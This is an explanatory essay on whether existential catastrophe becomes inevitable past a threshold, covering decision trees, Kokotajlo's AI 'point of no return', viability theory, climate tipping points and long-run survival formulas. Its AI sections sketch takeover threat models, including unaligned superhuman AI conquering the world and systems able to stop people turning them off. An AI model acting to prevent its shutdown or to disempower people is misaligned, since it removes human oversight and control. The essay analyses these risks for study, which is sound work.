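# Whether Catastrophe Becomes Inevitable Past a Threshold: Critical-Juncture Models of Existential Risk

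## What it means to say that catastrophe becomes inevitable

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who study the risk of such events often describe history as having certain moments when a wrong choice makes disaster inevitable. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, puts this view starkly, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed (quoted in Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024).

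Some writers apply the critical-juncture model to artificial intelligence. They place the juncture at a level of AI capability past which catastrophe becomes inevitable. This view combines four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### The terms

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can rebuild, and an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely follows Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the courses civilisation could realistically take. His final premise is that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans by AI systems would be such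 an event, though he grants that one can question this.

Ord counts only permanent losses as existential catastrophes, so by definition nobody recovers from one. His line about the decisive moment is therefore partly about what the words mean. It doesn't establish whether any particular event, such as building a certain AI system, is such a moment.

In political science, a critical juncture is a limited period in which several outcomes are open and the choice made has lasting effects. Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis includes a very small one. In October 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough to fire on the flotilla's other submarines, but this one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

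Path dependence is the tendency of earlier events to narrow or shape later options. A country that has laid all its railways to one gauge can still change to another, but every additional mile of track makes the change more expensive. A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a system starts to behave differently. Crossing one does not necessarily lead to a particular outcome, and the system may or may not be able to go back.

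For AI, the quantity in question is usually capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kasirzadeh traces the worry about superintelligence through the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" in 1966.

AI systems that write software and run experiments can help build their successors, and better successors can help more. If this loop keeps AI progress accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Whether this would happen depends on the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

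### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that catastrophe is inevitable past a threshold may mean any or all of the following:

- A threshold exists.
- Crossing it is hard to reverse.
- After the crossing, catastrophe is certain.
- The crossing itself is certain.

Crossing a threshold can be easy to reverse. Water freezes at 0°C and melts again when the temperature rises. But in Kasirzadeh's example of an abrupt transition, a glass shatters under increasing pressure, and easing the pressure does not mend it. Many systems lie between the two. A lake that fertiliser has turned murky may clear again, but only after the nutrients have fallen well below the level at which it clouded over.

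For AI, even the existence of a threshold has to be argued for. One candidate is the level at which AI capability outgrows human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. Neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap also does not show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the gap does not provide a universal safety threshold.

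Nuclear weapons show that crossing a threshold can be hard to reverse without making catastrophe certain. Ord holds that with the first atomic detonation humanity's power reached "the threshold where we might be able to destroy ourselves". Nobody has found a way to erase the knowledge of how to build the bomb, yet the catastrophe has not happened. Ord describes real danger and good luck in the near misses, but nothing in his account made catastrophe inevitable.

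Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, illustrate the same difference with two invented regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes over the earth, and its surveillance leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They want to say the catastrophe happened at the takeover, because from then on extinction was only a matter of time. In the second, a similar government takes over, but humanity keeps a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people should strive to avoid it for the same reasons as the first. But it is odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent.

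Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%. If a free future was secure beforehand, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If escape then becomes impossible, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which they count as another existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, it returns to 100. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out the choices behind such definitions, including whether to judge an event by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. This choice matters for the question of inevitability because, under the expected-value definition, an existential catastrophe can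 already have happened while recovery remains possible.

Showing that a process is hard to reverse also falls several steps short of showing that catastrophe is certain. Sienicki and Sienicki lay out an illustrative pathway: a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, these spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale disaster follows, preservation or recovery fails, and only then comes an existential outcome. Each transition needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. They attach no numbers, but if each of the six transitions had a 90% chance of following the one before, the whole pathway would have a chance of about 53%. Confidence about each step therefore falls well short of certainty about the outcome. The total risk could still be higher than 53%, because other pathways may lead to the same end and some transitions may happen together.

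Finally, catastrophe can be certain once a threshold is crossed even if the crossing itself is uncertain. A person might be sure that superintelligence would end humanity and also think that governments will probably forbid anyone to build it. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%, which gives 10% overall. Someone who thought the crossing only 10% likely, but catastrophe certain after it, would arrive at the same total. On Ord's figures, work to make the transition safe could remove much of the risk, while on the other person's, only preventing the crossing would help.

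Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does. This is stronger than a confident forecast. A forecaster may be 99% sure that competition will drive companies across some threshold, and still hold that they would not cross it if they chose otherwise. Conditional inevitability is the claim that an outcome is certain if some avoidable condition holds. It can sound as grim as fatalism, since both allow that disaster is certain past some point, but someone who accepts it thinks that people can still stop short of that point.

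Ord does not think catastrophe is inevitable. He writes that *The Precipice* does not present "an inevitable arc of history" and that human choices can still make all the difference. In a 2019 talk he said, "We are not hostages to fortune." He warns that humanity cannot survive many centuries if risk stays at what he takes to be its present level, so humanity must reduce it.

### A tree with ends that nobody can leave

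The path with forks can be formalized as a decision tree. Each node is a critical juncture, and each branch is a choice or its result. Some branches lead to further junctures. Others lead to bad ends, which are called absorbing states in probability theory because a traveller who reaches one never leaves.

Suppose a tree has five junctures, with a 20% chance of a wrong turn at each. If no wrong turn can be undone, humanity avoids catastrophe only by choosing well at all five, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%.

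Now suppose that people can reverse half of the wrong turns, and that after a reversal they continue to the next juncture. The chance of a fatal turn at each juncture falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance of avoiding every bad end rises to 0.9^5, about 59%. Nobody has become any wiser at the forks, and there are as many forks as before. In general, with n junctures, a chance q of a wrong turn at each and a share s of wrong turns that people can reverse, the chance of coming through is

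(1 − q(1 − s))^n.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on both the number of junctures and the share of wrong turns that people could reverse. With ten junctures and half of the wrong turns reversible, the chance is about 35%, slightly better than with five junctures and no reversible wrong turns. If people could reverse nine wrong turns in ten, the chance over five junctures would be about 90%. A count of the dangerous choices ahead is therefore not enough to estimate the risk.

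The tree also shows how catastrophe can be inevitable at the end of some branches even though choices at the start can still avoid it. The probability of catastrophe is 100% at a bad end, but at the start it is 67% in the harsher tree and 41% in the milder one.

The calculation so far treats the junctures as independent, but path dependence can raise or lower the risk. Suppose that a wrong turn leaves lasting damage even after people reverse it, so that the chance of a wrong turn at every later juncture is 40% instead of 20%. If half of wrong turns are still reversible, the chance of getting through five junctures drops from 59% to about 53%. If people instead learn from the first reversed wrong turn, and the chance of another at each later juncture falls to 10%, the chance of getting through all five rises from 59% to about 63%.

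Two further assumptions are more serious. First, the tree treats each branch as either closed or open, but whether a branch is closed depends on who is trying to leave it and with what tools. The idea of a point of no return, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has applied to AI, takes this into account. It is the moment after which a given set of actors, with given means, can no longer prevent an outcome with a stated probability. Second, the tree assumes that danger is concentrated at separate forks. Where danger is spread over time, the natural measure is a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses.

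### What each belief gives people reason to do

A person who thinks we have already crossed the threshold, and that catastrophe is now certain, has no reason to work on preventing it. But a person who accepts only conditional inevitability, meaning that catastrophe is certain if we cross the threshold, has reason to work on not crossing it. The more certain the catastrophe would be, the stronger that reason is.

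Those who think a crossing is hard but possible to undo can also prepare for recovery. In the five-fork tree, halving the chance of a wrong turn at every juncture raises the chance of coming through from 33% to 59%, and so does making half of the wrong turns reversible. The choice between prevention and repair therefore depends on which is more feasible and takes fewer resources. It also depends on how much harm a wrong turn does while it lasts, which the tree leaves out.

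Few people can be sure whether humanity has passed a threshold beyond which nothing can prevent catastrophe. Suppose someone is 90% confident that it has. If they are right, further effort is wasted. But there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and that effort may still help, which is a strong reason to act when the stakes are this large. To justify giving up, they would have to be nearly certain both that the threshold exists and that humanity has passed it.

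## How a point of no return is defined and calculated

People who hope to prevent a catastrophe need to date the threshold earlier than the catastrophe itself. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that this day might come years before any AI controls a government. It might also come before the milestones that forecasters usually try to date, such as the world economy doubling in four years.

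His concern was practical. Suppose someone expects an AI takeover in fifteen years and plans to spend the next six on a doctorate. If their chance to help will run out in five years, they will finish too late to help, even though the takeover will still be nine years away.

Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what people intend). Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AI could oppose theirs. The conquest of the world might then take years, but Kokotajlo considers it already too late to prevent. In the second, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than the methods for aligning them, while the money they earn creates too much political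 opposition to any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public life so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

Much of what rules out other outcomes in these stories is political, and so can change. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a later essay, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return, when AI systems can stop people from turning them off, from a "soft" one, when people could still turn them off in theory but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. The essay presents the soft point as about as irrecoverable as the hard one and likely to come first.

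A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence cannot mark a point of no return. The reader suggested that Xi Jinping might decide superintelligence must be stopped and bring China into line, or that voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect politicians who oppose it. The author replied that the soft point of no return is a condition where everything is so captive that no independent will to govern is left. This is a much stronger condition than a lack of interest in regulation, so governments that merely do nothing today would not meet it.

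### The falling ball

In the LessWrong discussion of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a reviewer agreed that the time to prevent an outcome comes before the outcome, but thought Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions. The reviewer illustrated this with a falling ball and a net of limited strength.

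Suppose someone drops a 1 kg ball from a height of 100 m. Without air resistance, it lands after about 4.5 seconds. After t seconds it is falling at 9.8t metres per second, so its momentum is 9.8t kg·m/s. (The reviewer measured the net's strength as a force, but the net has to absorb momentum.) A net that can absorb 20 kg·m/s must catch the ball within about 2.0 seconds, when it has fallen 20 m. A net that can absorb 40 kg·m/s can catch it as late as about 4.1 seconds, when it has fallen 82 m. A net that can absorb 45 kg·m/s will stop the ball at any height, since the ball's momentum is about 44 kg·m/s when it hits the ground.

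The ball falls the same way each time, but the point of no return comes at 2.0 seconds, at 4.1 seconds or never, depending on the net. So nobody could use that time to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed with this, and pointed out that he had defined the date relative to a "we", a group of people with some influence that could shrink. The reviewer still objected that influence in the real world is too complicated to vanish at one identifiable moment. In the reviewer's view, people who are pessimistic about AI should think that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on alignment. Kokotajlo had allowed in his post that control might be lost over several years, and that this might already have begun, but the reviewer thought the loss was in fact gradual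 and any single date was at best an approximation.

Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had much more five years ago, the point of no return comes when they lose most of what remains. This makes the concept useful for planning, but it also means the date changes with the year from which the loss is measured. Suppose a group could once have cut the risk by 40 percentage points, can now cut it by 4, and will later be able to cut it by 0.4. At each stage, the group would place its point of no return in the future, even after losing most of its original influence. Two people who give different dates may therefore disagree only about the year from which to measure.

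### A formal definition

These disagreements are easier to handle with the assumptions written down. Let s be the state of the world, and let Π be the set of policies that a particular group of people could carry out. Let B be the bad region, the set of states they want to avoid. Then define

V(s) = the highest probability of never entering B, starting from s, under any policy in Π.

For a chosen level α, the point of no return is the first time at which V falls below α.

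With the weaker net, V is 1 for the first 2.0 seconds and 0 after that, so every choice of α gives the same moment. When V declines gradually, the date depends heavily on α. Suppose V is 80% in 2026 and falls by 4 percentage points a year. The point of no return comes in 2031 for someone who insists on a 60% chance of safety and in 2041 for someone who would settle for 20%. V reaches zero in 2046. If governments then agree to a treaty that makes new policies feasible and adds 12 points to V in every year, all three dates come three years later. Adding policies to Π can never make the date earlier, because people can always ignore the new ones.

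Fatalism about catastrophe requires V = 0 when Π contains everything that anyone could do. A person who says "it is too late" often means something weaker, perhaps that V has fallen below 50% or that the few policies they consider realistic would fail.

The word "feasible" is ambiguous. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that, on the most generous reading, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the code of a friendly superintelligence. Similarly, some sequence of key presses would open a safe with a million possible combinations, but a person who doesn't know the combination and has one attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. Π should therefore contain only policies that people could follow using what they know at the time. On that reading, research can raise V even if nothing else in the world changes, and a group's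 ability to prevent disaster may grow for a while as it learns what the problem is.

The definition also differs from Kokotajlo's because V measures the prospects under the best policy, while he asks how much difference people can make. To capture his idea, let V₀ be the probability of avoiding the bad region if the group does nothing. The group's influence is then V − V₀. If V and V₀ are both 90%, the group has no influence, but the world is fairly safe. If V is 10% and V₀ is 0, the outlook is terrible, but the group can still cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The difference V − V₀ is therefore the relevant quantity for choosing a career, while V is the relevant one for judging whether humanity is doomed.

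Finally, V can rise again after falling below the chosen level, unless it has reached zero. Suppose researchers will learn next year whether a safety method works. V will rise to 80% if it works and drop to zero if it fails. If the two outcomes are equally likely, V is now 40%, their average. Someone who had set α at 50% would already have announced the point of no return, even though V has an even chance of rising back above 50% next year.

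### States from which people can still steer to safety

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with the case where probabilities play no part. A researcher specifies the acceptable states of a system and the actions a controller can take. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in acceptable states forever.

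A car approaching a wall is a simple example. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from the wall it is outside the viability kernel, although a passenger might notice nothing unusual. With better brakes, the same car at the same place and speed would be inside the kernel. The edge of the kernel is thus a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, and the car crosses it before any damage occurs.

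Leaving the kernel means that some harm is unavoidable, but the harm may be temporary. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) developed a finer classification that accounts for this possibility. They divide a system's states into desirable ("sunny") and undesirable ("dark") ones, distinguish what the system does by default from what people can make it do, and name the resulting regions.

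In a shelter, the system stays in the sun forever without any management. From a glade, people can steer it into a shelter without passing through the dark. In a backwater, people can keep the system in the sun only by managing it forever, because they can't reach a shelter from there. People can still reach a shelter from some dark states, but from a trench they can never get back into the sun.

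People in a lake must choose between staying in the sun by managing the system forever and going through a period in the dark to reach a shelter. The choice depends on how bad the dark period would be and how far they trust themselves to keep managing, so counting points of no return would not help them make it.

Of these regions, only the trench corresponds to an existential catastrophe, because the loss there is permanent. Showing that humanity will leave the desirable region does not show that it is heading for a trench, since it could instead enter a dark state that has a way out. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) adapted viability theory's algorithms to sort a model's states into these classes automatically. But someone first has to specify the model, the desirable states and the available actions, and there is no agreed version of any of these for advanced AI.

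### The last safe year for climate policy

Climate science has much better models, and researchers have used them to calculate dates for the point of no return. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (Van Zalinge and colleagues, 2017) combines viability theory for random systems with a method for estimating how the distribution of global temperatures responds to emissions. In *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues judged that study's models too idealised to give adequate dates and built a new one.

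The point of no return is the latest date by which the world must start cutting emissions to keep warming below a target in 2100 with a stated probability. One group of researchers calculated it by fitting a small model to simulations from dozens of large climate models, so that it reproduces the average and spread of their results. In this model, emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which raises the temperature, and random terms represent the uncertainty in both steps. Because the model runs quickly, the researchers could simulate each emissions path thousands of times and count how often the temperature in 2100 stayed below the target.

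Emissions in the model grow by 1% a year until a chosen starting year. After that, the share of energy from renewable sources rises from 14% by a fixed amount each year until emissions reach zero. At the moderate pace, the share rises by 2 percentage points a year, which takes 43 years. At the fast pace, it rises by 5 points a year, which takes about 17. Even the moderate pace is ambitious, since the renewable share rose by less than half a point between 2005 and 2015. An extreme case in which all emissions stop at once serves as an upper bound.

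The years below are the points of no return that Aengenheyster and colleagues found for limiting warming to 2°C without technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Pace of the change once it starts | 50% chance of success | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2 points a year) | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Fast (5 points a year) | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Extreme (all at once) | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

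The twelve dates span 34 years, although they all come from the same model. Moving from the moderate to the fast pace delays the date by ten years in every column. Accepting a 67% chance of success instead of 90% delays it by nine years. At the moderate pace and with a 67% chance of success, large-scale removal of carbon dioxide late in the century delays the date from 2035 to 2042. For a limit of 1.5°C, the corresponding date without removal was 2018, and for a 90% chance of success the moderate pace was already too slow in 2015.

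So the number of years left given in a headline depends on the choice of target, pace and acceptable risk, as well as on findings about the climate. Changing the baseline for measuring warming from the late nineteenth century to the eighteenth moves one of the dates for 1.5°C from 2022 to 2016.

The study also shows that little may change on the date itself. At the moderate pace, the point of no return for a 67% chance of staying below 2°C is 2035. If the world waits until 2040, the chance falls to 47%. That drop of 20 percentage points is a serious loss, but anyone who gave up in 2036 would be abandoning roughly even odds. If warming does pass 2°C, stopping it at 2.1°C still does less harm than letting it reach 3°C.

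The dates depend on simplifications, some of which make them too late. The small model keeps the ability of land and oceans to absorb carbon dioxide constant however much people emit, and it leaves out feedbacks that could set in at high temperatures. A path that exceeds 2°C in 2080 and then cools can also count as safe, because only the temperature in 2100 matters. Aengenheyster and colleagues accept that their dates may be somewhat optimistic. In their sensitivity tests, however, changing a single parameter moved the date by at most eight years, much less than changing the pace and the acceptable risk together.

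Another simplification, which works in the opposite direction, is that each path in the study follows a fixed schedule whether the century turns out hotter or cooler than expected. Governments can speed up if warming is worse than expected. A policy that responds to new information does at least as well as one that ignores it, so the true V may be higher than the study's probabilities.

One expert, reacting to the study in Science Media Center's *Klimawandel*, noted that many measures also need long preparation and planning before they can begin. If preparation takes five years, starting in 2035 requires a decision by 2030. The expert also warned that measures taken today can create path dependence that makes later targets much harder to reach.

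### Tipping points and the way back

The temperature in that study responds smoothly to emissions. Parts of the climate, such as ice sheets and ocean currents, may instead have tipping points, where a small additional push causes a large change that is hard to undo. The standard illustration is the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + a.

Here x describes the condition of the system, such as the extent of an ice sheet, and a is the outside pressure on it. When a = 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. A third equilibrium, at x = 0, is unstable, like that of a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys. The system moves to −1 if it starts anywhere below 0 and to 1 if it starts anywhere above 0.

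Suppose the system starts in the lower state and the pressure a slowly increases. The lower valley becomes shallower, and x rises from −1 to about −0.58. When a reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the lower state and the ridge meet and disappear. The upper state is then the only equilibrium, so x climbs to about 1.15.

If a returns to 0.38, the system stays in the upper state because that state still exists. Even if a returns to zero, x settles at 1, which is still in the upper state. The system returns to the lower state only when a falls below about −0.385, where the upper state disappears. Scientists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. To get back, people have to remove all of the original pressure and then apply the same amount in the opposite direction.

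Whether the tipping is reversible again depends on how far people can reduce a. Here the lower state counts as safe, and V measures whether people can ever restore it. If they can reduce a only to zero, V is zero once the system has tipped. If they can reduce it to −0.5, they can always restore the lower state, though the damage in the meantime may be severe.

Crossing the threshold of 0.385 briefly does not necessarily tip the system. If the system starts at x = −1 with a = 0, and a suddenly jumps to 0.5, x takes about 5.0 units of time to reach 0, where the ridge will be once a returns to zero. x slides back to −1 if a returns to zero before then, and continues to 1 if a returns later. With a smaller jump, to a = 0.4, people have about 17 units of time to bring a back to zero. If they can reduce a from 0.5 only to 0.3, the ridge is at about x = −0.34, closer to the starting point, so they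 have 3.9 units of time instead of 5.0.

In this example, the system crosses the threshold as soon as a passes 0.385, but the point of no return comes later. How much later depends on the size of the overshoot and on how far people can reduce the pressure afterwards.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the climate in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*. They used simple models of tipping elements, the parts of the climate that can tip, and drove them with warming that peaks and then returns to 1.5°C. A system could exceed its threshold without tipping if the overshoot was short compared with the time the system takes to change. Crossing a threshold may therefore not make tipping inevitable, although many people had assumed that it does. Slow systems, such as ice sheets and the overturning circulation of the Atlantic, can exceed their thresholds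 for longer without tipping than fast ones, such as the Amazon rainforest or the Indian monsoon.

Their result does not make overshoots safe, even if a brief one can be harmless in principle. It assumes that temperatures come down again, which would take large-scale removal of carbon dioxide or some other way of cooling the planet, and it treats each system separately. Wunderling and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades in a network model*, simulated four tipping elements that affect one another. Temporary overshoots raised the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with paths that reached the same final temperature without one.

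### Hothouse Earth

In climate science, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* that the planet as a whole might have a tipping point, possibly at around 2°C of warming. Past it, feedbacks such as thawing permafrost and dying forests would release more carbon, the extra warming would tip further systems, and temperatures would keep rising even as people cut their emissions. They called this path "Hothouse Earth".

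Steffen and colleagues wrote that such a threshold could exist, but that collective action could steer the planet towards a stable climate instead. If they are right, crossing the threshold would make further warming inevitable over centuries or longer, but not necessarily human extinction.

Their own estimates of the feedbacks are modest. For a world that warms by 2°C, they calculated that carbon feedbacks would add about 0.47°C by 2100, with a range of 0.24 to 0.66°C. If every degree of warming always caused another 0.235°C, the extra 0.47°C would cause a further 0.11°C, that would cause 0.03°C, and the total would settle at about 2.6°C. Warming would sustain itself without limit only if each degree caused at least one more. The published figures for this century therefore do not produce a hothouse by themselves, but this rough calculation cannot exclude one, because slow feedbacks continue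 after 2100 and each degree may cause more additional warming as the planet heats up.

Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather and climate service, made a related criticism in 2018. He pointed out that the paper was an essay that drew together existing research, with no new simulations of the whole process. The paper suggested that the risk might begin at 2°C, and the changes it described would take centuries or millennia.

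Simulations in which emissions stop give a more direct test, because temperatures should keep climbing if the planet is close to a threshold of this kind. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 models in which carbon dioxide emissions suddenly fell to zero. Over the following fifty years, the temperature changed by between −0.36°C and +0.29°C, with an average close to zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, likewise concluded in 2021 that projections for the next century show no abrupt change in global temperature, which rises almost in proportion to cumulative emissions. However, many of the models behind both findings leave out carbon from permafrost, and most leave out collapsing ice sheets, so they could miss some of the feedbacks in question.

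Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) added two of these missing feedbacks, carbon from the Amazon and from permafrost, to a model to test whether one tipping event would set off others (*High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies modestly amplified by Amazon dieback and permafrost thaw*). On a path close to current policies, the probability of triggering a tipping point averaged 62% across 16 systems. The two feedbacks increased the probabilities only slightly. So people will probably trigger several tipping points if policies stay as they are, but most of the danger comes from continued emissions, which people can still reduce, and little from a chain reaction.

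The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by Lenton and colleagues, concluded that the world has probably already crossed the threshold for warm-water coral reefs. Its central estimate of that threshold is 1.2°C of warming, and the planet has now warmed by about 1.4°C. Unless temperatures fall again, most of these reefs will die, severely harming the people who depend on them. Their loss would add little further warming, so crossing this threshold does not make crossing other thresholds inevitable.

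Ripple, Wolf and colleagues renewed the wider warning in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026). They argue that several parts of the Earth system may be closer to destabilising than scientists had thought, and that policymakers and the public are largely unaware of the danger. In their view, avoiding the trajectory would be hard, but much more achievable than turning back once the planet is on it. There is fairly strong evidence that crossing a threshold would be hard to reverse for individual systems such as ice sheets, but much weaker evidence that the whole planet has a single threshold. Nobody has established the temperature at which a planetary threshold would lie.

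## Whether risk that continues for ever makes catastrophe certain

Catastrophe could also be certain in the long run without any threshold. If every century brings some chance of disaster, and that chance never shrinks, disaster will eventually happen. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, finds it hard not to suspect that "in the long run we're stuffed" unless humanity comes up with something that radically changes its prospects.

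The argument is sound for a constant risk, however small. It fails for a risk that falls fast enough.

### The survival formula

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. The probability that humanity survives until then is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. A total hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, a total of 1 leaves 37%, and a total of 5 leaves less than 1%. The chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the total hazard over all time is finite.

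The version for separate periods, such as centuries, multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

Sₙ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ),

where q₁ is the risk in the first century, q₂ the risk in the second, and so on. If no single risk is 100%, this product stays above some positive number exactly when the sum of all the risks is finite.

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If it stays there, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about one in 80 million. If the risk instead halves each century, to one in twelve and then one in twenty-four, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 70%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about the same, because the risks after the tenth century add up to less than 0.05 percentage points.

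Catastrophe can be certain even if the risk falls every century. Suppose the risk in the nth century is 1/(6n), so that it is one in six in the first century, one in twelve in the second and one in eighteen in the third. The chance of survival is about 60% after ten centuries, 28% after a thousand and 9% after a million. It tends to zero because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

None of these cases contains a threshold. With a constant risk of one in six per century, eventual catastrophe is certain from the start, and no century is a turning point. A later fall in risk can remove that certainty. If humanity came through ten such centuries and the risk then began to halve each century, starting at one in twelve, the chance of surviving for ever would rise from zero to about 84%. The formula takes the future hazard rate as given, so it supports only conditional inevitability,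 meaning that catastrophe is certain if people never bring the risk down. Fatalism would need a further argument that people can't bring it down.

The formula also doesn't imply that catastrophe will come soon. The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural events such as asteroid impacts is below one in 870,000 per year. If that rate never fell, extinction would eventually be certain, just as it would be at one in six per century. But humanity would have even odds of lasting about 600,000 years at the lower rate, compared with about 380 years at the higher one.

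Someone who is unsure how the risk will develop should not regard catastrophe as certain. If they give equal weight to the constant one-in-six risk and the halving risk, they should put the chance of surviving for ever at about 35%. If humanity is still here after ten centuries, they should be about 81% confident that the risk was falling, because survival would have been much more likely in that case.

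### A time of perils

Many people who think that existential risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering that science lets them save and take lives on an enormous scale. Some accept limits on what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord hold similar views about humanity. Some scientists had suggested that we see no aliens because every technical civilisation destroys itself, but in 1978 Sagan called such despair "quite premature" (quoted by Nielsen (2023)).

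The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether there are good reasons to expect risk to fall, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and later in *High risk, low reward*. He points out that the perilous period would have to be short. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two perilous centuries, but only an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying this weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first has good reason to concentrate on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

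His model also has a constant risk after the perils, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. At 0.1% per century, however, humanity could expect to last about another thousand centuries. To have a chance of surviving for ever, people would have to keep reducing the risk.

The value of preventing a catastrophe now also depends on whether the risk will later fall. Suppose every century of human life has the same value and the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries' worth of value. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only 1 point, but the expected future is fifty centuries long, so the gain is again half a century. Thorstad concludes that a high risk does not by itself make prevention overwhelmingly valuable. Prevention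 can be much more valuable if the risk will soon fall. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, but the same cut is worth less than half a century if the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries.

People usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still, so a fall in risk needs explaining. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should grow enough, or how it would reduce the risk so much. For example, a more united humanity would take more account of dangers to everyone. But if a country with 5% of the world's people started to act for all of them, it would be acting for only twenty times as many people, and Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than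 a factor of twenty.

Others expect safety to come from settling space, since one asteroid can't destroy several planets. But Ord estimates the natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century, and most of the one-in-six total risk he estimates comes from human activity. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic that had killed everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away.

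Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. His objections show that the case for a large, early fall in risk is weak, but not that the risk will stay high. Nobody has good evidence that it will stay constant over thousands of centuries either.

### Whether growth could end the perils

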